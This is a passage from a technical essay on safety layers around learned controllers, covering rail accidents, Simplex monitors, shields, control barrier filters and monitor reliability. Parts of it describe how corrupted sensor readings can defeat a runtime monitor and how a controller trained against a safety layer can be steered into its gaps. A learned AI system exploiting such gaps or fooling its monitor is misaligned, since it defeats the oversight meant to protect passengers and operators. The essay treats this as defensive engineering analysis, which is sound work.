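On 24 July 2013, a Spanish express train entered the Angrois curve outside Santiago de Compostela at 179 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. Every vehicle derailed and 80 people died, according to the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014), which gives excessive speed as the cause. Sideways acceleration on a curve increases with the square of the speed, so it was about five times what it would have been at the limit ((179/80)² ≈ 5).

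The signals were correctly clear because the track ahead was free. The driver was on a work-related phone call and did not brake in time. The train was running under ASFA, a Spanish protection system. An expert witness told the lower house of Spain's parliament that ASFA supervised trains only near its signals, whereas ETCS would supervise the permitted speed along the whole route. The witness considered this gap the main cause of the accident.

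The railway had installed ETCS on much of the line, but had withdrawn permission for this type of train to use it between Ourense and Santiago. The trackside ETCS equipment also ended a few kilometres before the curve. ETCS was therefore less certain to have saved the train than the comparison with ASFA suggests. However, *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026) reports that most drivers are convinced it would have.

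After the accident, the infrastructure manager, Adif, installed extra ASFA beacons on the approach to the curve to brake trains that were going too fast. The existing system could therefore have protected the curve if these beacons had been installed earlier.

Responsibility for that gap has been disputed. After the European Railway Agency reviewed the Spanish investigation, CIAF, the commission that had carried it out, defended its independence (CIAF, 2016). In July 2024 a court convicted the driver and Adif's former head of operating safety, as Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024) reports. In January 2026 an appeal court acquitted the safety head and upheld the driver's sentence of two and a half years.

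Finding the problem required listing the hazards on the line and checking which equipment covered each one. This would have shown that no equipment covered the hazard at this curve. More thorough testing of ASFA would not have revealed the problem, because ASFA worked as designed. If a learned ATO had been driving instead of a person, a component built to Basic Integrity would have been the only protection against a high-speed derailment.

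### How stopping traffic can create danger

People take over when equipment refuses to act or is out of service, and they are much less reliable than a SIL 4 system. Let n be the number of overrides a year at a junction, e the chance that the signaller makes a serious mistake in checking, and c the chance that a conflicting train is there. If the mistakes and the trains are independent, the expected number of dangerous movements a year is

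R = n × e × c

Suppose e is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100 (invented figures). One override a year then gives R = 10⁻⁵. An interlocking function with a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is allowed to fail dangerously about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, so one override a year carries slightly more risk than the function. With 100 overrides a year, the risk is more than 100 times the function's.

A stricter safety layer can make a junction more dangerous. If engineers add a check that prevents very few accidents but often stops trains needlessly, staff will override the layer more often. A controller that causes many stops could have the same effect if staff respond the same way.

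The formula also underestimates the risk in cases like Bad Aibling. When the interlocking blocks a movement because a train is actually there, c is 1, so only the signaller's check can prevent a dangerous movement.

System Bahn argues that if fallback procedures noticeably disrupt the service, the problem is that faults are far too frequent. Railways should reduce the faults and keep the procedures strict, rather than make the override easier so that trains run on time.

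### Has the risk already come down?

Railways have spent decades tightening override rules, recording what staff and trains do, and fitting ATP to more lines. The British record suggests that these measures work. When RAIB published its Salisbury report, its chief inspector said the crash was the first collision between two passenger trains at significant speed that RAIB had investigated since it began work in 2005. The Talerddig collision was the first fatal one between trains in more than 25 years.

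This is good evidence that collisions are rare, but weaker evidence about how safe overrides are. If Britain's 2,936 signal failures in 2023–24 were typical of a year, and each led to one override, there would have been about 73,000 overrides in 25 years. At the rate of one dangerous movement per 100,000 overrides, from the invented figures above, we would expect fewer than one dangerous movement in that time. So the absence of fatal collisions doesn't show that overrides are any safer than those figures assume.

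ETCS had automatically applied the full brake 17 times in 21 days on one of the two trains in the Talerddig collision. The operator, Transport for Wales, did not know how often this was happening because it lacked the software to analyse the recorded data. According to RAIB, better access to the data might have revealed another problem on the approach to the loop, where the warnings for one speed limit could hide the first warnings for the next.

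Britain's revised standard on overruns, published in March 2025, no longer accepts ATP alone as a reason to skip a detailed assessment, and it adds guidance on slippery rails. Transport for Wales has changed its sander test to check the circuits that were faulty, and has briefed drivers on the emergency sander. It is too early to tell how much difference these changes will make.

Wider use of ATP would probably have prevented the collision at Tempi, where the trains had no working ETCS protection. ATP offers less protection against an authorised override, which lets a train move without the normal permission. But an override can leave some protection in place. When a signaller authorises an ETCS train to proceed without a normal movement authority, the onboard equipment still enforces a low speed limit, typically 40 km/h. With the reaction time and deceleration used above, a train at that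 speed stops in about 100 m on good rails, or 180 m if the deceleration is halved. Two trains that meet under this limit have a fair chance of stopping if the drivers can see far enough ahead. Designers of other safety layers could likewise make an override lower the plant's permitted speed, pressure or power, so that a mistaken override does less harm.

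## How are safety layers built around learned controllers?

An interlocking deals mostly with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a section is occupied or a route is locked. Speeds, water levels and temperatures vary continuously, and a plant can look normal when it is already too late to save it. Engineers have three main designs for a safety layer in such cases:

- **Simplex** hands control to a simpler, trusted controller.
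- **A shield** removes unsafe actions from the learned controller's options.
- **A safety filter** changes the learned controller's command just enough to make it safe.

Like an interlocking, all three let through only commands that keep the system in a safe set, whatever the controller outputs.

### Simplex: a trusted controller takes over

Seto, Sha and colleagues presented the Simplex architecture in 1998. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. It has a high-performance but unverified controller, a simple safe controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the unverified controller can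 be a neural network, conventional software or even a human pilot.

The hard part is deciding when to switch controllers. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable set R is a smaller set of admissible states from which the safe controller can keep the system in R forever.

A train travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and assured braking of 0.8 m/s², needs 290 m to stop. If its movement authority ends 300 m ahead, its state is recoverable. If the authority ends only 200 m ahead, the state is still admissible because the train has not passed that point, but no controller can now prevent it from doing so. A monitor that waited for a violation would therefore switch too late. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes confusing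 admissible states with recoverable ones as a common error in applied work.

The monitor must also switch one step early, since the learned controller could take the system out of R before the next check. A common method is to shrink R by the furthest the state can move in one control cycle and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. The monitor can also predict where the proposed command would lead. Either way, the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safe controller run correctly in every cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses.

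ATP supervising ATO already has much the same structure. ATP is the monitor, and its safe controller does nothing except brake.

### Shields: solving a game in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game. The system chooses actions, and its environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of a model. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. Before the controller starts work, a program finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The standard method is:

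1. Start with every state that is not itself unsafe.
2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead out of the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then allows an action only if every outcome the model permits lies in the winning region.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

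The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If it opened at 94, 6 litres could flow in over the three seconds with none flowing out, and the tank would be full. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

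A shield can sit before the controller and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and replace any unsafe action. The second arrangement works even with a controller that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, in both arrangements, the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model.

An interlocking works much like a shield placed after the dispatcher. The winning region is an inductive invariant, like the one for the toy junction, but a program, rather than an engineer, finds it. Safety is easier to guarantee with the interlocking, because the trains stay safe even if it refuses every request. No single valve setting keeps the tank safe, since leaving the valve open eventually floods the tank and leaving it closed eventually empties it.

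The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If a fault let 3 litres a second into the tank, the readings would contradict the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts this as a win for the system, so the shield no longer has to block anything. A real installation would need to raise an alarm or switch to a fallback at that point.

Some newer shields use probabilities. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a chosen threshold. In one test, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 forced an agent crossing slippery ground near lava to keep a minimum distance from it. But an agent that took an independent risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 decisions would have a 63 per cent chance of ending in the lava (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The tool also offers a threshold of zero, which corresponds to an interlocking's rules.

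When nobody has an exact model, a shield can estimate one from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The shield prevented every safety violation once its estimates were calibrated, but this result doesn't cover the period before calibration. The method also needs a backup controller and a safe set that engineers worked out beforehand.

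### Safety filters: the smallest change that keeps the system safe

A safety filter uses a function h(x) of the system's state x. The function is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. Suppose that under a command u the state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition a command must satisfy:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

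The left side is the rate at which h changes. When h is large, the system is far from danger and h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. The positive number α sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. If every state has an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

The filter then solves an optimization problem in every cycle:

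minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to the condition above

Here u_nom is the learned controller's command and U is the set of commands the equipment can carry out. If u_nom already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest command that does. If h starts at or above zero, the filter keeps it there.

For systems of this form, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that other systems lead to harder problems, for which it is difficult to guarantee an answer before the next cycle. Near the boundary, a filter can also switch on and off rapidly and wear out the equipment it controls.

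### A filter for a learned train driver

For a train with distance D left on its movement authority, a suitable function is the distance left minus the distance needed:

h = D − v·t − v²/(2b)

Suppose a learned driver controls the same train, at 20 m/s with 300 m of authority left. The train needs 290 m to stop, so h is 10 m. The filter checks once a second and works out where each command would leave the train at the next check.

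| Command for the next second | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed | h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 20 m/s | 280 m | 290 m | −10 m | vetoed |
| Brake at 0.8 m/s² | 19.2 m/s | 280.4 m | 268.8 m | 11.6 m | allowed |

A layer that could only choose between coasting and full braking would now apply the full 0.8 m/s². A filter can instead apply the gentlest braking that keeps h from going negative, about 0.37 m/s², which leaves the train with 280.2 m, exactly the distance it needs. Passengers would hardly notice the difference from ordinary driving.

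The continuous condition gives a similar answer. If a is the deceleration, h changes at the rate −v + a(t + v/b), which here is −20 + 27a. The condition becomes

27a ≥ 20 − 10α

The train must brake at 0.37 m/s² or more with α = 1 per second, and at 0.56 m/s² or more with α = 0.5. With α = 2, the condition permits coasting. Coasting satisfies the condition at that instant, but a computer that checks once a second would hold the command for the whole second and end with h at −10 m. A filter that runs in steps therefore has to look ahead to its next check, as in the table.

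The filter must also keep track of the commands it has already issued. The table assumes that the brakes act immediately. If they take 2 seconds to respond and the filter commands braking now, the train will still stop in 290 m. One second later, the train will have 280 m left, but a filter that added the full reaction time again would wrongly calculate that the train needed 290 m.

When h reaches zero at 20 m/s, the condition requires braking at 20/27, or about 0.74 m/s², which the train can achieve. The required braking is below b at every speed, so this filter always has a solution if b is right. If the rails are slippery and the train can brake at only 0.4 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition, and the optimization problem has no solution.

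Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study conflicts between safety limits and equipment limits. They provide tests for linear systems that show in advance where both can be satisfied. One example is a double integrator, an object whose acceleration the controller sets directly, which is also the simplest model of a train. The tests can reveal a badly designed filter, but they rely on the stated braking limit, so they would not have detected the leaves on the line at Talerddig.

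### Simplex on physical machines

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two machines driven by neural networks. In each machine, one chip ran the neural network under ordinary Linux and ran the monitor and safe controller in a separate software environment. The network could reach the motors only through that separate environment.

One machine was a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. Its state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The recoverable set, from which the safe controller can restore balance, was the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, where the matrix P defines the ellipsoid's shape and size. The monitor switched to the safe controller when xᵀPx reached 1 and switched back only when it fell below 0.1, to keep the two controllers from alternating rapidly. In the run that Nesti and colleagues show, a push drove the pendulum towards falling, the safe controller restored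 its balance, and the network then resumed control.

The monitor also checked that the network's commands were up to date. Over 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. If the network missed its deadline, the monitor could switch to the safe controller instead of reusing an old command.

But the monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, while the guarantee requires checking the state that the network's next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that time was short, the ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never arose in their tests. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the pendulum's properties by 5 per cent, and found no point from which the safe controller failed. This is reasonable engineering evidence, but weaker than the proofs for interlockings.

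The other machine was a small rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor without hitting anything. Its monitor measured distances with lidar, a laser sensor, and used three zones around the rover instead of equations. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person released it. Nesti and colleagues chose these limits by experiment, and checked the forward zones by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

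The side zones were small because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor 2 m wide. One justification was that the network's output could never exceed 1 m/s, so part of the protection depended on the untrusted network itself. A simulated attack then doubled the network's output to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved but finished the course, with the zones limiting its speed. One successful run is little evidence that the side zones are large enough at that speed.

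### What happens when the model is too simple

Engineers usually have to draw the recoverable set cautiously, so Simplex often takes over earlier than necessary. Two safe controllers can cover more situations than one, because the monitor needs only one of them to be able to recover. Jäger and colleagues gave a choice of safe controllers to a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path.

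For each safe controller, a program calculated in advance the regions from which that controller could recover on bends of different sharpness. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. During driving, the monitor looked up the regions for the bends ahead. Each lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds.

In four sets of 1,000 simulations, a fault reversed the steering for three seconds in each run. The robot never deviated by more than 0.98 m, which was within its limit. With two safe controllers, the monitor let the faulty controller stray 0.44 m on average before taking over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each safe controller alone.

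These simulations used the same simplified equations as the calculation, with no wheel slip. On the real robot, predicting one cycle ahead failed badly, and the robot strayed as far as 11.4 m. The monitor had to look further ahead and so switch earlier:

| Prediction on the real robot | Largest deviation | Within 1 m? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | no |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | no |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m | not always |
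| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | yes |

At 0.5 seconds, each safe controller kept the robot within the limit on its own, but the pair failed in 3 of 43 interventions. At 0.75 seconds, all 70 interventions succeeded. With 95 per cent confidence, this result rules out only failure rates above about 4 per cent per intervention.

Jäger and colleagues used a neural network as the controller, trained to imitate a human operator, with a prediction of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, it never deviated by more than 0.41 m.

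The proof was correct for the simplified robot, but the physical robot's safety depended on a margin the researchers found by experiment. Railways have the same problem with b, but they have measured braking for far longer and on far more trains.

### A shielded metro driver

In *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, Zhao (2023) trained neural networks to drive simulated trains on Chengdu's metro Line 17. The networks learned to save energy, keep to the timetable and avoid jerky motion. A shield replaced any command that would break the speed rules, using a search program to choose the safe alternative with the best expected result.

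No train exceeded its speed limit on any section. Zhao also tested the shield by replacing the network's commands with continuous full acceleration. On one section, the shield corrected 102 commands in a run of at most 146 steps. This test is useful for any safety layer because it shows what happens when the controller contributes nothing to safety.

Zhao trained an additional network on the best complete runs so that the controller would learn to avoid unsafe commands itself. With one learning method, this reduced the shield's interventions from 18–104 per run to fewer than one. Most calculations took under 0.02 seconds, well within the usual control cycle of 0.2 seconds, though Zhao does not give a guaranteed maximum.

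The shield had no effect on punctuality. On one section with a scheduled time of 86 seconds, the trains took 136 seconds on average. When a network trained on one section was used on another, a run scheduled for 276 seconds took 1,147 seconds.

The protected property was also fairly easy to enforce. The simulator supplied the exact speed, the route had no steep slopes, and the shield did not have to detect other trains. Zhao's experiment shows that a learned driver can work under speed limits, but it adds little evidence on how to enforce them, since ATP already does so on working metros.

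### When a camera has to read the signals

The German research project KI-LOK studied a harder problem, a train that relies on a neural network to recognize signals. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated the train in a small shunting yard. They wrote a formal model of its control system in B, which Paris also used for Metro Line 14. The model should be safe if the network always recognizes the signals correctly. They then connected the model to a real network, YOLOv8, which processed images from videos of the track.

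Two layers dealt with the network's mistakes. A shield contained a map of the signals. It ignored any signal that the network reported at an unmapped location, and stopped the train if the network detected no signal where the map had one.

The other layer used certified control, in which the AI must supply evidence for each decision and a much simpler program checks that evidence. Here the evidence was the part of the image where the network had found a signal. The checker used conventional image processing to look for features such as the signal's outline, and rejected the detection if they were missing. Engineers can verify such a checker by ordinary methods because it is small and always gives the same answer for the same image.

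Gruteser and colleagues ran each combination 500 times:

| Protection | Distance travelled (arbitrary units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Checker only | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield only | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without a safety layer, the train was perfectly safe only because it hardly moved. The network kept detecting stop signals that were not there, and the train stopped at the first one. Each layer solved this problem, but the train was less safe with both the shield and the checker than with the shield alone.

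The checker sometimes rejected correct detections. Suppose the network detects a signal giving permission to proceed, and the signal then changes back to stop. If the checker wrongly rejects the network's detection of the change, the train continues on its old permission and passes the stop signal. The shield does not prevent this, because the train has already detected a signal at the location marked on the map.

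When an interlocking refuses a command, it always errs towards stopping traffic, but the checker can leave a train free to move by rejecting a stop signal. Gruteser and colleagues tried exempting stop signals from the checker, and 80.4 per cent of runs were then safe. The difference from the shield alone was small and could easily be chance. Another remedy would be to give each permission an expiry time, which would also have worked for the old track data at Wenzhou.

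Even the best arrangement that let the train make progress produced a dangerous situation in about one run in six. Gruteser and colleagues attribute this to their imperfect network and to signals it failed to detect. A current network would probably do much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI can now achieve. The interaction between the two layers is the more lasting result, because it came from the design and would be hard to notice by testing either layer alone.

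### How closely these layers resemble an interlocking

| Layer | States | Model of what happens next | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway interlocking | discrete | known layout and rules | track circuits or axle counters |
| Pendulum, Nesti and colleagues | continuous | known equations | angle sensors |
| Rover, Nesti and colleagues | continuous, sorted into zones | none, limits set by experiment | lidar |
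| Delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues | continuous, divided into cells | simplified equations | estimated position |
| Metro train, Zhao | continuous, sorted into speed bands | known, in simulation | exact speed from the simulator |
| Shunting train, Gruteser and colleagues | discrete | known layout and rules | neural network reading images |

Continuous states are not the main obstacle, because engineers can divide them into cells, as Jäger and colleagues did, or use a function such as h. ATP has supervised continuous speeds for decades.

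A poor model is a more serious problem, but a margin can compensate for it if engineers can measure the model's error. The delivery robot stayed within its limit once it looked 0.75 seconds ahead instead of 0.05.

Of the five experimental systems, the shunting train had the logic most like an interlocking's, but it also had the worst safety record. Its discrete model of the yard did not help when the network misread a signal. Safety proofs for an interlocking assume reliable input from components such as track circuits, and replacing a track circuit with learned perception removes that reliable input.

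### When the monitor's readings are wrong

Faulty readings can defeat any of these designs, and an attacker may produce them on purpose. Al-Eryani asks how many corrupted measurements a Simplex monitor can tolerate in a mobile phone network where a learned controller balances load between cells. Many of the measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can easily own.

For example, a monitor can determine the level of a water tank from three gauges even if one of them gives an arbitrary reading, because the two good gauges agree. If there are only two gauges and they read 40 and 90 litres, the monitor cannot determine which is right. Tolerating q bad gauges takes 2q + 1 gauges in total, because with only 2q, half could read one level and half another.

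Al-Eryani extends this to systems that change over time, where a monitor can also infer one quantity from the history of others. The monitor can tolerate q corrupted channels if the remaining measurements still determine the state after any 2q channels are removed, a property called 2q-sparse observability. Al-Eryani proves that this property is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to keep the system safe without interrupting the learned controller unnecessarily. The sufficiency proof assumes noiseless measurements, a known linear model and no switching delay. The condition is still necessary when there is noise.

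In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel. An attacker who corrupted two could make a dangerous state produce the same readings as a safe one. A monitor that treated those readings as safe never switched, and the load deviation rose to 53 times the overload threshold.

A more cautious monitor considers every state that fits the readings and switches to the fallback if any of them is too close to danger. It kept the network safe under the same attack. But an attacker can trigger the fallback at will by pushing the system towards the safety boundary, so the network stays safe but performs worse.

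Adding trusted sensors helps more than improving the algorithms. Base stations have internal counters that handsets cannot forge. In one layout, installing a third such counter raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six, because the trusted counters were then enough to determine the state by themselves. Two counters side by side also worked better than two far apart. The monitor can tolerate more corruption if it has to estimate only the total load and not the load in each cell.

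The result also applies to accidental faults, since a broken sensor can give arbitrary readings. When a train disappears from the track circuits, as on the Washington Metro, the system may be unable to identify the faulty circuit. It can still assume the worst case, as the cautious monitor does, and hold the following train.

Copies of the same neural network are likely to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would be a poor substitute for trusted sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The rover did this only in part. Its monitor used lidar and no camera images, but the neural network steered by the same lidar, so one faulty sensor could have given both wrong data.

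*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a learned perception component should report an estimate of its uncertainty, and report "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. The safety layer could then treat "unknown" as dangerous, just as a railway interlocking treats a dead track circuit as an occupied section. Unlike a track circuit with a broken wire, however, a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

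## Does an independent layer still protect when the controller optimizes?

Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command in one situation in 1,000, and its safety layer would miss a dangerous command in one situation in 10,000. Multiplying these rates correctly predicts an accident in one situation in ten million only if the layer is no more likely to fail where the controller errs than anywhere else.

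### Why the failure rates don't simply multiply

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. The method relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running a million tests on 27 versions written from one specification. The individual programs were very reliable, but multiple programs failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict.

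Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why. Some situations are harder than others, and a situation that defeats one program is more likely to defeat another, even if the two teams never spoke. Here is how that could look for the controller and the layer, with invented figures:

| | Hard situations (1% of all) | Other situations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | 1 in 10 | never | 1 in 1,000 |
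| Layer fails | 1 in 100 | never | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both fail | 1 in 1,000 | never | 1 in 100,000 |

The overall rates are the ones from the start, and within the hard situations the two fail independently. Yet they fail together 100 times as often as the simple product suggests. In general,

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure in each particular situation. The covariance is positive if the same situations are hard for both. In the worst case, the controller errs in every situation where the layer fails, and the rate is one in 10,000, so the controller's own good behaviour adds nothing.

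A neural network and a braking calculation may well tend to fail on different inputs, which would help. But nobody can measure the covariance of their failures at the rates that matter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for very reliable software. The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. The lower cost doesn't necessarily make the versions more independent.

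Both parts can also fail because they share a component, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On the Cambrian line, one stopped thread both lost the speed restrictions and hid the loss. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe a less obvious case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and a fault in the one in control kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The monitor had its own measurements and logic, but its alarm still depended on the status of the fuel computers.

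### A bound that does multiply

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. It comes from the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

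Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. The argument goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the combined system can't fail, because B acts correctly on every demand.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails on every demand where A fails.
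3. The combined system therefore fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Knowing that B has a flaw somewhere tells an assessor nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_B is the probability that B has any dangerous flaw, whereas in the earlier product it was how often B fails. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

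Testing can support a figure such as 10⁻³ for A. The figure for B is a judgement based on how simple B is and how thoroughly engineers have analysed it. Littlewood and Rushby considered values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but used 10⁻² because nobody had experience of assigning such probabilities. A formal proof is strong evidence for a low p_B, but it doesn't make p_B zero, because the specification may be wrong.

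### What remains when nobody trusts the controller

Now let A be a learned controller and B the layer around it. If nobody will make any claim for the controller, p_A is 1 and the bound becomes p_B, or 10⁻², so all the protection comes from the layer.

This means that there is a 1 per cent chance that the layer has a dangerous flaw, not that one demand in 100 ends in an accident. A layer without such a flaw will stop the controller every time, for as long as it runs, but the bound assumes that a flawed layer lets every dangerous command through. That is very pessimistic for ordinary use, since a flawed interlocking still blocks nearly every conflicting request, but much less so if something is looking for the flaw.

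A developer might object that p_A is not really 1, because the controller erred on only one demand in 1,000 during tests. But step 4 of the argument needs A's failures to have nothing to do with B's flaws. That is reasonable for a reactor protection system that engineers wrote without reference to the backup. It is not reasonable for a controller trained against the layer. If the layer has a gap and using it earns reward, training can steer the controller into the gap. The safe version of the bound is then

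P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B

and the first factor could be close to 1 even for a controller with an excellent test record, if its developers tested it against an idealised layer without the gap.

Littlewood and Rushby's own caveat is that nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails during testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and trust B less. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the requirements are sound, with p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 10⁻³, and a 10 per cent chance that they are not, with p_A = 10⁻² and p_B = 10⁻¹. The averages are about 10⁻³ and 10⁻², as before, and their product is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the products is 10⁻⁴, more than eight times as high.

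Their remedy is to set aside a probability C for everything that could undermine both systems at once, and treat the rest as independent:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit British nuclear assessors recommend for common-cause faults. This doubles the example's result to 2 × 10⁻⁵. With C at that level, no improvement to A or B can bring the total below 10⁻⁵.

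Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, needs no such allowance and gives a confidence level instead. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent sure that p_B is too, can be 85 per cent sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to a 15 per cent chance that this very low failure rate is wrong. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) still treated dependence between beliefs as unresolved by the original bound.

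### From rare demands to constant ones

The calculations so far have been per demand. How often people get hurt also depends on how often demands occur, which the controller strongly influences.

IEC 61508 classifies safety functions by how often they must act. A low-demand function, such as a system that shuts down a plant when the pressure gets too high, must act at most once a year. A high-demand function must act more often, and a continuous-mode function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, as a railway interlocking does. The standard grades low-demand functions by their probability of failing on a demand, which must be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. It grades the other two by dangerous failures per hour, using the same bands as railways.

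The difference matters because a shutdown system can break without anyone noticing until it has to act. Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures and T the time between tests. A hidden failure lasts half the test interval on average, so the chance of finding the system broken at a random moment is about λT/2. If d demands arrive per year, and they are rare, the accident rate is

d × λT/2

Suppose the shutdown system develops hidden failures at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, staff test it once a year, and a demand comes once a century. The accident rate is then one per million years. If a new controller needs the shutdown system every minute, any hidden failure leads to an accident within a minute, long before the next test. The accident rate then equals λ, or one per 5,000 years, which is 200 times as high with the same shutdown equipment.

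Flaws in the logic are different because they don't develop over time, so repeating the same demand a thousand times gives the same result each time. But a controller that works near the limit presents the layer with many slightly different situations, and the designers could have got any one of them wrong.

Optimization tends to push a plant toward the limits set by its protection system. If lower pressure saves energy, running at the lowest pressure the system allows saves the most. A human operator usually keeps some distance from that limit to avoid the trouble and paperwork of an unplanned shutdown, but a learned controller keeps only as much distance as its reward makes worthwhile.

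Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues show in *Learning When to Act* (2026) both how far this can go and that it is avoidable. They trained controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone. Each controller chose a command and how long to hold it, and earned more reward for holding it longer. A Simplex layer supervised the controllers, and a controller lost 100 points each time the layer took over.

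When the reward for long intervals was high, some controllers overshot the limit and the layer had to intervene continually. In a variant where the controller had to use a fixed long interval on the pendulum, the layer took over on 80.6 per cent of steps. But controllers trained with SAC, another learning algorithm, needed no interventions in any of the three systems, however high the reward for long intervals. The layer and the penalty were the same, so engineers preparing a safety case can't infer the demand rate from the design of the reward.

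The demand rate can also change after training. For the pole on a cart, the layer intervened on about 0.04 per cent of steps under normal conditions, but on 13.9 per cent when Haroon and colleagues made the system 30 per cent lighter than the controller was designed for. Training on a range of weights removed the problem, but developers have to know which conditions to vary.

### Random requests and searching ones

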